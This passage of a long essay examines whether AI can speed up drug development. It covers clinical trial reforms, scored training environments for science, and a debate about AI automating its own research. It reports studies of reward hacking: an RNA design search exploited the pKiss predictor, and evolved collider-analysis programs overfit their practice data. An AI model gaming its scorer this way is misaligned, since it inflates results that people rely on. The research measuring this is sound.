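Cheaper drug design could strengthen this bias. Ben Liu, who runs Formation Bio, recalls in Century of Biology that when he pitched a promising drug to a large company, it told him it already had more good drugs than it could afford to develop. If AI adds to that surplus, companies will probably choose the drugs they can test soonest. An AI learning from the results would then have a lot of data on advanced cancer and little on ageing or prevention.

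### Changing how trials run

Other proposals would change how researchers run trials. Each shortens a different part of the total time, but most don't shorten the wait for biological effects to appear.

| Proposal | What it shortens | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Let early trials start without the regulator's prior permission | Set-up | Recruitment and the drug's effect on the body |
| Adaptive trials, which change course as results arrive | Number of patients, and follow-up if the trial stops early | Waiting for enough outcomes to judge |
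| Shared or simulated control groups | Number of patients | Follow-up of everyone on the new drug |
| Selecting patients likely to respond | Number of patients | Screening, and the same follow-up |
| Using AI to find patients | Recruitment | Follow-up |
| Validated surrogate endpoints | Number of patients and follow-up | The surrogate's own response, such as two years for bone |
| Using AI in the regulator's review | Review | Everything before the application |

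Teslo's model for early trials is Australia, where most early trials need approval only from an ethics committee, though the regulator must be notified and can stop an unsafe study. She says trials there start about twice as fast as in the United States, though this rests on informal interviews. In the US, a company must also apply to the FDA, which has 30 days to object. Removing that wait would save only a month, so most of the gain would have to come from simpler preparation.

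In another essay for Asimov Press, Teslo reports that critics accuse her of treating biotechnology like a casino. They say that easier trials would expose patients to more bad drugs, and that companies should design better drugs instead. Her argument about learning is a reasonable reply, but volunteers would still face a risk, so the ethics committees would need enough expertise to judge it.

Adaptive trials let researchers drop a weak dose or stop early if a drug is clearly working. But researchers can't check the data repeatedly and stop at the first good result. With five checks at the usual 5% significance threshold, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14%, so they have to require stronger evidence at each check.

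Testing several drugs at once takes fewer patients if the drugs share a control group. Five separate trials with 100 patients per group need 1,000 people, while one trial with five drugs and a single control group needs 600. The British RECOVERY trial tested several COVID-19 treatments this way in 2020, with very simple paperwork in ordinary hospitals. About three months after the first patient enrolled, its investigators announced that the cheap steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths within 28 days from 25.7% to 22.9% of patients. This is good evidence for Teslo's side because the trial detected a modest effect quickly. However, the pandemic let the trial enroll patients quickly, and the endpoint took only four weeks to measure.

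Some companies want to replace part of the control group with data from earlier patients. Mahajan's *AI After Drug Development* gives the example of Unlearn.AI, which uses past Alzheimer's trials to simulate how patients would have fared without the new drug. The comparison could mislead if ordinary care has improved since the old trials. The data are also hard to get, because earlier researchers often kept only the one or two measurements they needed and may have thrown the samples away.

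Mahajan works for Noetik, a company that uses AI to predict which cancer patients will respond to a drug. Accurate predictions could make trials smaller. If a drug helps only a quarter of patients, its average effect across everyone is a quarter as large, so by the sample-size rule the trial needs about 16 times as many people as one that enrolls only responders. A perfect test for responders would make the smaller trial possible, although researchers would have to screen four people for each one they enrolled. Mahajan admits it isn't obvious that any of this clinical work has produced useful results yet.

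AI companies have begun to make their own policy proposals. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) calls clinical trials "the Real Bottleneck" and cites an estimate that AI tools for designing trials, finding patients and monitoring safety could shorten them by more than 20%. It puts the average length of a drug's trials at nearly 7.5 years, so a 20% cut would still leave about six. OpenAI asks governments to open up medical data, give researchers access to advanced AI and invest in laboratories and trial capacity. These measures would help with recruitment and set-up, and shared trial data could have saved SABRE years. But none of the policy proposals deals with endpoints, which largely determine how long patients must be followed.

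In 2025 the FDA began using AI in its own reviews and qualified its first AI tool for drug development, AIM-NASH, which helps assess liver disease in trials. Faster reviews can't save much more time, because the average review time has already fallen from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992, according to OpenAI.

The number of applications may become a bigger problem than the speed of each review. Amodei told Patel that AI will discover drugs faster than the approval system can handle, and that a system designed for drugs that barely work should require less evidence when a benefit is obvious. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) also predicts many new drug candidates, but warns about requiring too little evidence. It predicts that companies will push for shorter or smaller trials, and sometimes for approval without a traditional trial of effectiveness.

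A regulator could reduce that risk by approving a drug on a surrogate and requiring the company to keep following the same patients. The drug would reach people sooner, and the regulator would be more likely to catch a dangerous one. But the results on fractures or survival, from which an AI would learn the most about whether the drug had worked, would arrive no earlier.

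## Can science be turned into tasks that are checked quickly?

Even a faster trial takes years to show whether a drug prevents fractures or lengthens lives. To train a model sooner, developers can give it scientific tasks that a computer scores in minutes. They call each task, together with its data, tools and scoring program, a training environment.

Cost is another reason to turn science into tasks that can be checked quickly. Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, write in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that one biological experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars, while a model can attempt a coding task 64 times for very little. They report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one model on 24,667 coding tasks. Attempting that many laboratory tasks 64 times each, at $500 per experiment, would cost about $790 million.

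Four kinds of task avoid most of the delay of real-world testing. A model can solve a problem that needs only a computer, analyse existing data, predict the result of a completed experiment, or write a plan that another model grades against a list of criteria.

### Finding particles in simulated data

*Reward-Driven Collider Physics Challenges for Self-Improving Agentic AI via Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Liu and Gonski, 2026) presents six tasks based on the work of physicists at particle colliders, which smash protons together and record the debris. In each task, a model gets a description, some practice data and 30 minutes to write an analysis program. Another program then runs the model's program on hidden data and scores it from 0 to 1.

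The scores are continuous, so a slightly better analysis gets a slightly higher score, and a program can score higher than the best human result. Some tasks multiply several measures together, so a program that fails completely on any one of them scores zero. In the search for an unknown particle, one measure is how well the program finds the signal, and another is whether its own selection creates false bumps in the data.

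| Task | What the program has to do | Scores of leading models | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiggsML | Pick out collisions that produced a Higgs boson | 0.71–0.73 | 0.73 (winner of a 2014 contest) |
| Unfolding | Correct measurements for distortions in the detector | 0.79–0.84 | 0.70 (simple method) |
| LHC Olympics | Find a particle without knowing its properties | 0.20–0.91 | 0.44 (simple method) |
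| CaloChallenge | Imitate a detailed simulation of photons hitting a detector | 0–0.74 | 0.64–0.72 (published models) |
| TrackML | Join about 100,000 points into particle tracks | 0–0.77 | 0.92 (winner of a 2018 contest) |
| Diphoton search | Find zero, one or two particles and measure their masses | 0.49–0.78 | 0.69 (hand-written program) |

The researchers invented the diphoton search for the study, and it is the only one of the six they used for training. Some particles decay into two photons, and physicists can work out the particle's mass from the photons' energies. On a graph of these masses, a particle appears as a small bump on a smooth background. Of the 12 hidden datasets, four contain no particle, four contain one and four contain two.

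If the program's estimate of a particle's mass is wrong by d GeV (the unit physicists use for particle masses), it earns this credit:

c = (e^(−2d²) − e^(−2)) / (1 − e^(−2))

An exact answer earns 1, an error of half a GeV earns about 0.54, and an error of 1 GeV or more earns nothing. When a dataset contains at least one particle, its score is:

2 × (total credit) / (number of real particles + number claimed)

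A program that finds one of two particles exactly and misses the other scores 2 × 1 / (2 + 1), or 0.67. When a dataset contains no particle, a program scores 1 for claiming none and 0 for claiming any. Four of the 12 datasets contain no particle, so a program that never claims one scores 0.333 overall.

### What training on the search changed

Qwen3.8-27B improved the most. It is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download and retrain it. When the researchers asked it for a program without letting it test anything, its 32 attempts averaged 0.116. Fifteen crashed and three contained no code.

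Yue and colleagues first ran the model without changing its weights. It revised and combined its own programs over 20 generations, and the programs that scored best on synthetic practice data survived. Of the roughly 2,300 programs it tried, the one that did best on the practice data scored 0.644 on the hidden data. The researchers then trained the weights, first by having the model imitate its best programs and then by reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight programs at a time, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

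| | Overall | No particle | One particle | Two particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, one attempt | 0.116 | 0.281 | 0.029 | 0.037 |
| After imitation, one attempt | 0.342 | 0.641 | 0.195 | 0.189 |
| After reinforcement learning, one attempt | 0.457 | 0.938 | 0.255 | 0.180 |
| Before training, 30-minute session | 0.516 | 1.000 | 0.122 | 0.426 |
| A program that never claims a particle | 0.333 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
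| Hand-written program | 0.689 | 1.000 | 0.599 | 0.468 |

Training nearly quadrupled the model's score for a single attempt. But about 85% of the gain from reinforcement learning came from the datasets with no particle, where the right answer is to claim nothing, and the score on those with two particles didn't improve. The trained model still did worse in one attempt than the untrained model did with half an hour to test and revise its work. The trained model's score approaches those of the leading models, at 0.683, only if someone uses the hidden scores to pick the best of its 32 programs. Yue and colleagues call this an optimistic upper bound.

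The score did lead to one good scientific practice during the evolution stage. About a third of the model's first programs assumed that the background would have the same shape as in the practice data. From the second generation on, none did, and the surviving programs estimated the background from each new dataset, though nobody had told the model to do this. Estimating the background this way matters in real experiments too, because simulations never match the detector perfectly.

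Later generations lost some of this progress. Between generations 12 and 20, the average score on the hidden data fell from 0.626 to 0.509, even though practice scores were higher than ever. The programs had started claiming particles that weren't there. A smaller, 4-billion-parameter model raised its practice score from 0.33 to 0.55 but scored 0.333 on the hidden data, the same as a program that never claims a particle.

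### Hidden checkpoints

Analyzing real data often takes many steps, and a single score at the end can't show which steps were useful. *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SciDisco, a training system from Shanghai AI Lab that rewards steps along the way.

SciDisco uses software to gather public scientific datasets and a language model to propose hypotheses about them by filling in templates. It keeps a hypothesis only if a reference analysis runs properly and produces findings that a program can check. Each task has a hidden evidence graph, a map of the steps a sound analysis should contain and which steps must come before others.

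Suppose the task is to decide whether a river's summer flow has fallen over 30 years. The hidden steps might be to inspect the records, fit a trend, check that the data suit the statistical method, and repeat the analysis without the drought years. The model is given the question and the data, but not these steps. Each time it runs some code, a program checks whether the output completes a step that is now due. If there are N steps, each one earns 1/(N + 1), and so does submitting a valid conclusion. Here N is four, so each is worth 0.2.

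SciDisco trained Qwen3-14B, another open-weight model, first on correct demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning. The demonstrations raised its success rate on DataSciBench, a test of data-analysis tasks, from 32.4% to 46.8%. From there, ordinary reinforcement learning, which scores the whole attempt, raised it to 49.5%, while rewarding the steps raised it to 56.3%. This is good evidence that checkpoints help, because both versions started from the same demonstrations.

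On DiscoveryBench, which asks for a hypothesis that fits a dataset, the score rose from 20.0 to 35.2. GPT-5 Mini graded each hypothesis by comparing it with a reference answer. Results were weaker on DABStep, which uses business data. The score there rose from 12.4% to 17.8%, while a rival system built on a smaller model scored 38.9%.

SciDisco also gives no credit for an action that combines several analyses, though a researcher might fit the trend and test the method in a single piece of code. The model may therefore be learning, in part, how to divide up its work for the checker.

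Xu and colleagues caution that passing the checks is only a proxy for scientific quality. A pass shows that a step was valid for the task, not that the model discovered anything new. The model could hardly make a new discovery in this kind of task, because the reference analysis has already found the answer.

### Predicting experiments that somebody has already run

Dyno's RNA test grades predictions against existing measurements. So do many of the tasks in *Apodex Discovery* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a collection of scientific problems from the AI company Apodex.

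One of its problems concerns the protein shell of a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. Laboratories have made many variants of this shell and recorded which ones assemble properly. The model predicts which variants do, and a program compares its predictions with the measurements. Apodex puts each result on a scale from 0, for a trivial method, to 1, for the best attainable result. If guessing were right 50% of the time and the best attainable accuracy were 90%, a model that was right 80% of the time would score (80 − 50) / (90 − 50), or 0.75.

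Apodex uses these tasks to test AI systems, but a developer could use the same score as a training reward. The measurements come from real viruses, so they aren't limited by what a simulation leaves out. As with Dyno's test, though, the model can't get a quick score for anything that nobody has measured.

A model could still learn something about choosing experiments from a large set of past results. Suppose a laboratory has measured 10,000 variants. The model could pick 100 of them to "test", see those results a few at a time, and earn a reward based on the best variant it found. Each round would take seconds, so the model could practise thousands of times. But it would be learning to choose from a list, and in a new project somebody has to draw up that list.

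### Marking by rubric

Some useful work, such as a plan for an experiment, has no numerical answer to check it against. An expert can often tell whether the plan is good before anyone carries it out. A rubric turns that judgement into a list of criteria, each worth some points, so that another model can do the marking. OpenAI uses rubrics this way in the research part of the FrontierScience test, where each answer earns up to ten points and needs seven to pass.

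For a plan to test a muscle drug in mice, a rubric might give three points for assigning the mice at random, three for testing treated and untreated mice at the same time, two for keeping the testers from knowing which mice had the drug, and two for using enough animals. Mithril's antibody study would have lost points on the first two criteria, and a grader could have pointed this out before the experiment began.

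Kourabi and Patel suggest using rubrics to reward a model's steps when the final result is slow to arrive. Human experts still write most rubrics, although some companies are trying to have models write them too.

A plan can earn marks on a rubric for mentioning randomisation even if it would randomise badly, and a model trained on those marks will learn whatever phrases earn them. Wang and colleagues guard against some of this by marking what a system did. The marker sees the system's recorded actions but not its private reasoning, and doesn't know which system it is or whether its final answer was right. This should make persuasive wording less useful, but it can't help if the criteria are wrong. Experts write the criteria from what they already believe, so a rubric is a poor way to reward the kind of theory that experts have rejected in the past.

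### Paying for information

SciDisco gives the same reward for inspecting the data as for the test that decides the question. A better reward might depend on how much is learned from each experiment. In *Discovery Foundation Models*, a 2026 position paper, Yang, Yin and Wu point out that a negative result can save months of later work, a benefit that a score for the final answer wouldn't reflect.

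In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed measuring what an experiment teaches by how much uncertainty it removes. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each hypothesis, the sum covers all hypotheses, and the result is in bits. Information gain is the entropy before the experiment minus the average entropy after it.

If two hypotheses are equally likely, the entropy before a test is −(0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.5), which is 1 bit. A perfect test removes all the uncertainty, so it provides 1 bit of information.

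If the test is right only 80% of the time, whichever hypothesis is true, its result leaves one hypothesis with a probability of 0.8 and the other with 0.2. The remaining entropy is −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2), or about 0.72 bits, so the test provides about 0.28 bits, less than a third of the information from a perfect test.

The weaker test may still be the better choice. If it takes one day and the perfect test takes 30, it gives 0.28 bits a day compared with 0.03. Rewarding a model for information per day or per dollar could teach it to make this trade-off, which is a large part of designing experiments. Each repeat of the test adds less information. Two independent tests with 80% accuracy give about 0.46 bits together, because the second often only confirms the first.

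A model that reports its own probabilities could inflate its reward by reporting certainty after every test. A trainer who knows the right answer can fix this by rewarding log₂(p after / p before), where p is the probability the model gives to the true hypothesis. If a test is right 80% of the time, a model that correctly moves from 0.5 to 0.8 gains 0.68 bits when the test is right and loses 1.32 when it is wrong, for an average gain of 0.28. A model that reports 99% gains 0.99 bits when the test is right but loses 5.64 when it is wrong, for an average loss of 0.34.

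This works for practice problems, but in real research nobody knows the right answer yet, and the true explanation may not be on the list. Astronomers who thought that either a hidden planet or cosmic dust was disturbing Mercury's orbit could have gained a full bit of information from a perfect search for the planet, even though both explanations were wrong. None of the training studies here used information gain as its reward.

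### Forty-three successes and one

Reward hacking is a danger in all four kinds of task. *Auditing Discovery Claims* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it can inflate a result.

Researchers tested a search program on designing RNA molecules. An RNA strand folds back on itself as its letters pair up, and in some shapes, called pseudoknots, the pairs cross. For each of 60 pseudoknots, the program looked for a sequence that would fold into that shape. It checked its attempts with pKiss, software that predicts how RNA folds. The researchers counted a design as a success if pKiss predicted exactly the right pairs, and the program succeeded on 43 of the 60 shapes.

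The researchers then ran the 43 designs through two other predictors that the search had never used. ProbKnot agreed on two designs and ShapeKnots agreed on three. All three predictors agreed on only one. Nobody made any of the molecules, so the drop from 43 to 1 is a drop in agreement between computer programs, not in confirmed discoveries.

A good design could easily fail all three predictors, so the results don't show that 42 of the designs were bad. When the researchers tested the predictors on 80 natural pseudoknots, pKiss recovered the crossing pairs in 20% of them, ShapeKnots in 11% and ProbKnot in 4%.

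A comparison with DesiRNA, an existing design program, is more convincing because it uses the same targets. DesiRNA looks for sequences whose folded shape has low energy, rather than sequences that satisfy pKiss. Its designs also passed pKiss on the same 43 targets, and ProbKnot confirmed 26 of them, compared with two from the search program. That suggests the search program was exploiting pKiss. But ShapeKnots confirmed only one of DesiRNA's designs, and none passed all three predictors. ProbKnot also uses much the same energy figures as DesiRNA, which may be why they agree. Laboratory tests would be needed to settle which designs fold correctly.

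Searching against a predictor sometimes works better than this. Chen and colleagues built a second program whose designs had to satisfy both pKiss and ProbKnot, and they asked six leading AI models to write programs for the same purpose. On targets that both sides solved, ShapeKnots confirmed 29% of the designs from two of the AI-written programs, compared with 9.5% of those from the researchers' own program. The other four had run into time limits, so the result may not be typical.

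Researchers should keep at least one scorer out of training and run it only once the designs are final. The collider study did this with its 12 hidden datasets, which showed that the later generations were getting worse.

### Answers that the model has already read

Hiding a task's answer is of little use if the model learned it from a published paper. Five of the six collider tasks come from public contests with well-known solutions. On HiggsML, every model used the same general method and roughly matched the 2014 winner, which may reflect either skill or training on text about the contest.

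The problem is worse for predicting past experiments. If a model has memorised 30% of the results and guesses the rest with a 50% chance of being right, it will score 65% on average (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) and appear to understand some biology. Reinforcement learning could then reward it for memorising results.

Apodex disqualifies an attempt if it finds leaked data, and keeps the system from looking up answers elsewhere. These measures don't remove what the model already remembers. Unpublished results, like those in the CASP protein contest, are safer, but each can be used only until it is published and enters the next model's training data. Clean tasks will therefore run out unless new experiments keep supplying results.

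### Problems that happen to be checkable

Apodex surveyed 561 industries, collected 423 important problems and chose 20 for its first release. Every problem needs an objective way to recognise a solution. Even in software, most candidate tasks are unusable. Kourabi and Patel describe a project that started with 450,000 changes to public code and ended with 21,336 usable tasks, less than 5%, because most changes lacked suitable tests or a clear description.

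In science, this selection can train a model towards the wrong goal. *AI4X Roadmap* (Dale, Kazeev et al., 2025) says that most automated materials laboratories optimise properties that are easy to measure on a small sample and neglect whether a factory could make the material. The result is "champion" materials that nobody can produce at scale. A model trained on thousands of such tasks would become very good at finding materials that do well in small-sample tests, whether or not a factory could make them.

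SciDisco has a similar bias because it drops any hypothesis whose reference analysis doesn't produce a finding the program can check. Real datasets often can't answer a scientist's question, and noticing this early can save a lot of work, but a model trained only on answerable questions gets no practice at it.

### Analysis or discovery?

So far these tasks have mostly trained analysis. Qwen's programs crashed less often and contained fewer false claims, and SciDisco's model got better at working through a dataset in a sensible order. There is little evidence that the tasks teach experimental design, because neither model chose what to measure. Letting a model choose from past results and rewarding information gain both look like promising ways to teach that skill.

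Yang and colleagues argue that such training can't lead to discovery, because people have already chosen the question, the variables and the score. If the data leave out the variable that matters, a better search won't find it. They think a system that makes discoveries must also be able to reject a question or decide to measure something else.

Their argument sets too strict a standard for some discoveries. If a trained model's program found an unknown particle in real collider data, that would be an important discovery, even if people had told the model to look for bumps and explained how to count them. Much of drug research is also a search for something people can already describe. For these problems, a model that analyses data more reliably could find things that people have missed.

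Their argument is stronger when nobody knows what to look for, and the existing results provide very little evidence about that case. In a fair test, the trained and untrained versions of a model would get the same laboratory budget and the same unsolved problem, and a separate laboratory would check what each one found. None of these studies included such a test, which would be as slow and expensive as the experiments the quick tasks were meant to avoid.

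## Would an AI that got better at AI research also get better at biology?

A model might become a good biologist without practising biology. On the indirect route, AI first gets better at AI research, and people then apply the stronger model to other sciences. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* is an August 2026 debate about this idea between Dwarkesh Patel and Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Patel broke Greenblatt's case into three claims:

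1. A computer can check enough of AI research for a model to practise it.
2. Once AI does all of AI research, several years of AI progress could happen in one.
3. The resulting models would be good at almost any job, including jobs they never trained for.

Their examples of such jobs were making computer chips, running a company and winning votes in Congress. They didn't mention biology, but it would have to be on the list for the indirect route to produce new medicines.

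### Practising on small models

Greenblatt thinks companies can turn AI research into a large set of small, scored tasks. A model might get eight chips and have to train a copy of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to a given accuracy as fast as possible. Anthropic's test of how much Claude can speed up training code is one such task. In other tasks, the model could build an image classifier, or write a program that gets better at a video game as it plays. A trainer could also plant a subtle bug in a training recipe and reward the model for finding it.

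He thinks AI research is in some ways easier to learn from than mathematics. A mathematician often can't tell whether a proof is close, whereas someone trying to double the speed of a training run can see when they are halfway there. Improvements also tend to compound instead of interfering with each other. Ten changes that each make training 10% more efficient would together make it about 2.6 times as efficient (1.1¹⁰).

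He thinks the hardest part to practise is deciding what to include in a very large training run, because a company gets only a few tries. Companies can get more practice by training smaller models, and he thinks they already do. Biologists similarly test drugs in mice, but a small language model is much more like a large one than a mouse is like a patient.

Even so, small models are also only a proxy for large ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that better methods made the main stage of training 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models, but only 1.5 times for small ones. If many improvements help only at large scale, a model that practises on copies of GPT-2 won't learn to find them.

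Patel's main doubt about the first claim is whether such practice would teach a model to come up with new concepts. His example is scaling laws, formulas that predict how a language model's errors fall as it gets more data and computing power. They helped companies train much better models, but a researcher trying to speed up one small training run would have had little reason to look for them. Greenblatt replies that the big ideas in AI are shallow compared with those in mathematics, and that scaling laws take only a few minutes to explain. He thinks progress depends more on getting many small details right. Patel suspects the easy ideas will have run out by 2030.

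### Agents on two open questions

Most tests of AI research give the agent a score to improve, so they can't settle this disagreement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead took the central questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it was built for.

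Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to run the model, and access to chips for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers graded its work as they would a conference submission. On a scale of 1 to 6, they gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey by Kirgis and colleagues beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The agents' first hypotheses were also reasonable and resembled those the human researchers had started with.

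The problems began when the first experiments gave disappointing results and the agents dropped their best ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the persona project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other project, after a few detection methods failed, the agent decided to argue that no method of that type could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

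The agents could ask a separate AI reviewer for criticism. The reviewer never accepted a draft, and it identified many of the faults that the human reviewers found later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, although both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model spent the whole budget in just over two days but made most of the same mistakes.

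A company could train models on the verdicts of a reliable AI reviewer. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether this reviewer recognises good research or rejects everything.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic restricts its use for advanced AI research. Newer models may also have better judgement. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But that figure comes from Anthropic itself, and making one good decision is easier than managing a project for six days.

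The same mistakes would take longer to correct in biology. An agent that wrongly abandons an idea in AI research can often test it again the same day. If it wrongly abandons a drug after a study with too few mice, somebody first has to suspect the mistake, and correcting it then takes weeks or months.

### How much does AI speed up AI research?

Greenblatt's median guess for the second claim is that full automation of AI research, which he expects around 2030 or 2031, would produce four or five years of AI progress in one year. Some of today's progress comes from using more computing power, which wouldn't grow that fast, so he estimates that AI would need to make about eight years' worth of improvements in methods to make up the difference. The resulting jump would be about as large as the one from GPT-3, released in 2020, to Mythos, which he thinks used roughly 1,000 times as much computing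 power. It would have to happen within a year, with a far smaller increase in computing power.

So far, AI has increased the amount of code much more than the pace of research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review is now the bottleneck at Anthropic, and that the company calls this a case of Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues report that the lines of code each Anthropic engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their own productivity gain at about fourfold.

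In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, roughly a sustained doubling of the company's pace. It also judged Opus 5 "not close to substituting" for its researchers and engineers.

Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong this feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep speeding up without any more people or computing power. In simplified notation, the condition is:

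r × e × c > 1

Here r is how much faster methods improve when research effort grows faster. They set r at 1 because the efficiency of training methods and the resources going into research have both roughly tripled each year. The term c is how strongly better methods raise a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They estimate c at 6.5. The unknown is e, the proportional increase in research effort from each extra point on the index. With these values, e must be above 1/6.5, or about 15%.

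With c at 6.5, doubling training efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. If each point made research about 15% more productive, this would roughly double research productivity, which is just enough to keep progress steady as improvements became harder to find. A larger gain in productivity would speed progress up.

To estimate how much each point actually raises researchers' productivity, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If AI made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive over that period, each point raised their productivity by about 9% (4^(1/16) = 1.09). A 15% gain per point would have required them to become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times,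 which by the same arithmetic would be only 2% to 4% per point.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that methods improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research resources still tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so a true fourfold gain would be enough. They also expect the value of each point to rise as models take on more of the work. Their calculation suggests that AI progress is not yet feeding on itself, but it doesn't rule out that this will start soon.

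Any acceleration might also be brief. If code already runs at 50% of a chip's maximum speed, AI can make it at most twice as fast, and further gains have to come from somewhere else.

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert predicts that AI will do more and more of the work of building AI, but that friction will keep progress closer to a straight line than an exponential curve. Agents are good at improving one score, but the best researchers have to make many ideas work together. A model that predicts text more accurately also isn't always more useful. Lambert remembers the excitement about AutoML, software for designing AI models automatically, during his PhD between 2017 and 2022, but it never changed his job.

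Lambert also doubts that a company can make good use of thousands of agents at once. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas. And people will still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

Greenblatt could reply that a fully automated researcher would think of its own work, so the limit of 300 tasks a day would disappear. But the agents in the Kirgis study were weakest at choosing what to do next, and more copies of an agent with poor judgement would mostly repeat its mistakes. Lambert's case is therefore strong for current models but weaker for the ones Greenblatt expects in 2031.

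### Do the gains carry over?

Models will probably keep improving even if the feedback stays weak, so biology could benefit from the indirect route without an explosion in AI progress, but only if the improvements carry over to biology.

Dario Amodei told Patel in early 2026 that models already carry over much of what they learn on checkable tasks to tasks that are hard to check. He compared this with early language models. GPT-1, trained on a narrow collection of fiction, did poorly on other kinds of text, while GPT-2, trained on a wide range of web pages, could do things nobody had trained it to do, such as roughly estimating house prices from a list of examples. He expects reinforcement learning to generalize more broadly in the same way as companies extend it from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

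Amodei was 90% confident that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. Part of his remaining doubt was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a fundamental discovery like CRISPR. He was almost certain that AI would manage these too. If it didn't, he expected it to still master all the verifiable tasks and many of the others.

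His comparison supports training on many subjects more than it supports the indirect route. GPT-2 became more general because it read more kinds of text, not because it became extremely good at fiction. By the same logic, a model that practises biology alongside code should become a better biologist than one that practises only AI research.

Greenblatt also says it is hard to name a mental task at which models haven't improved a lot since GPT-4. That is good evidence that models have improved broadly, but weak evidence about why. Over the same period, companies used more computing power, collected better data and paid experts in many fields to help with training, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement in one field came from practice in another.

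Patel thinks expert data were essential, and doubts that anyone could have made GPT-3.5 much better at coding without the examples and tasks that skilled programmers wrote. Greenblatt replies that AI companies spend perhaps 10 to 20 times as much on computing as on data, and that losing the last few years' growth in expert data wouldn't have mattered much. Patel answers that the economy would stop without oil, even though oil makes up only about 1.5% of it. He is right that something can be important despite a small share of spending, but that doesn't show that AI needs ever more expert data.

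Greenblatt expects future models to need less training for each job because they will learn as they work. Companies could teach them to do this by training them in a huge variety of unfamiliar situations. Such a model could start at the chip maker TSMC knowing little about its factories and learn the work on the job. He sees early signs of this in programming. A current model can spend an hour on a large program and understand it about as well as a person who has spent a few weeks on it, though not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years.

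Patel objects that a brilliant graduate put in charge of negotiations with Iran wouldn't know what to do. Greenblatt thinks a fast learner with time to practise and talk to experts would do fairly well. Patel's second objection, which is harder to answer, is that a model building its successor can quickly check whether the new model writes better code, but can't check whether it would run a company well without letting it run one. Greenblatt suggests testing the new model on unfamiliar tasks that take a few days and assuming that the skill extends to longer ones. That could work for planning an experiment or analysing its results, but a few days is too short to find out whether a model can choose targets that help patients.

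Cunningham and colleagues say that improvements in AI research might not carry over to other fields. They separate the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that help the rest of the economy, and their condition for self-sustaining acceleration includes only the narrow ones. AI could therefore keep getting better at improving AI while progress elsewhere slowed for lack of data. They imagine breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry alongside slow progress in messier fields. For drug discovery, that would mean better molecules but not necessarily better knowledge of which proteins to target.

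### What the mathematics shows

The most impressive results so far have been in mathematics. By August 2026 models had settled open questions, in some cases by finding a counterexample to a well-known conjecture. Patel said he had not seen them produce a new theory on the scale of group theory, the study of symmetry, which is now used in much of mathematics. Greenblatt agreed, but said that models were already finding small new ways of thinking about problems and would go on to find larger ones.

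In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. If most of them hold up, they will be strong evidence that AI can do more than rearrange what people already know. But a model can solve a mathematical problem by reasoning alone, because a proof follows from its assumptions and doesn't depend on experiments.

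To test the third claim directly, researchers could give one copy of a model extra training on code and mathematics, and another copy the same amount of training on general text. Both copies would then direct the same laboratory on several biological problems, and the researchers would count how many rounds of experiments each needed. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Mythos Preview's high score on Dyno's RNA task is encouraging, but that model may have learned a lot of biology in training.

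### Facts that nobody has measured

Even if all three claims are true, a model can't work out a biological fact that depends on something nobody has measured. Almost everything needed to understand a program is in its files, but much of what happens inside a human cell is still unrecorded.

Suppose a drug reduces lung scarring in mice. On one explanation, the protein it blocks also drives scarring in people. On the other, people have a second pathway that takes over when the drug blocks the first. Bayes' theorem shows how the existing data D should change the odds between the explanations H₁ and H₂:

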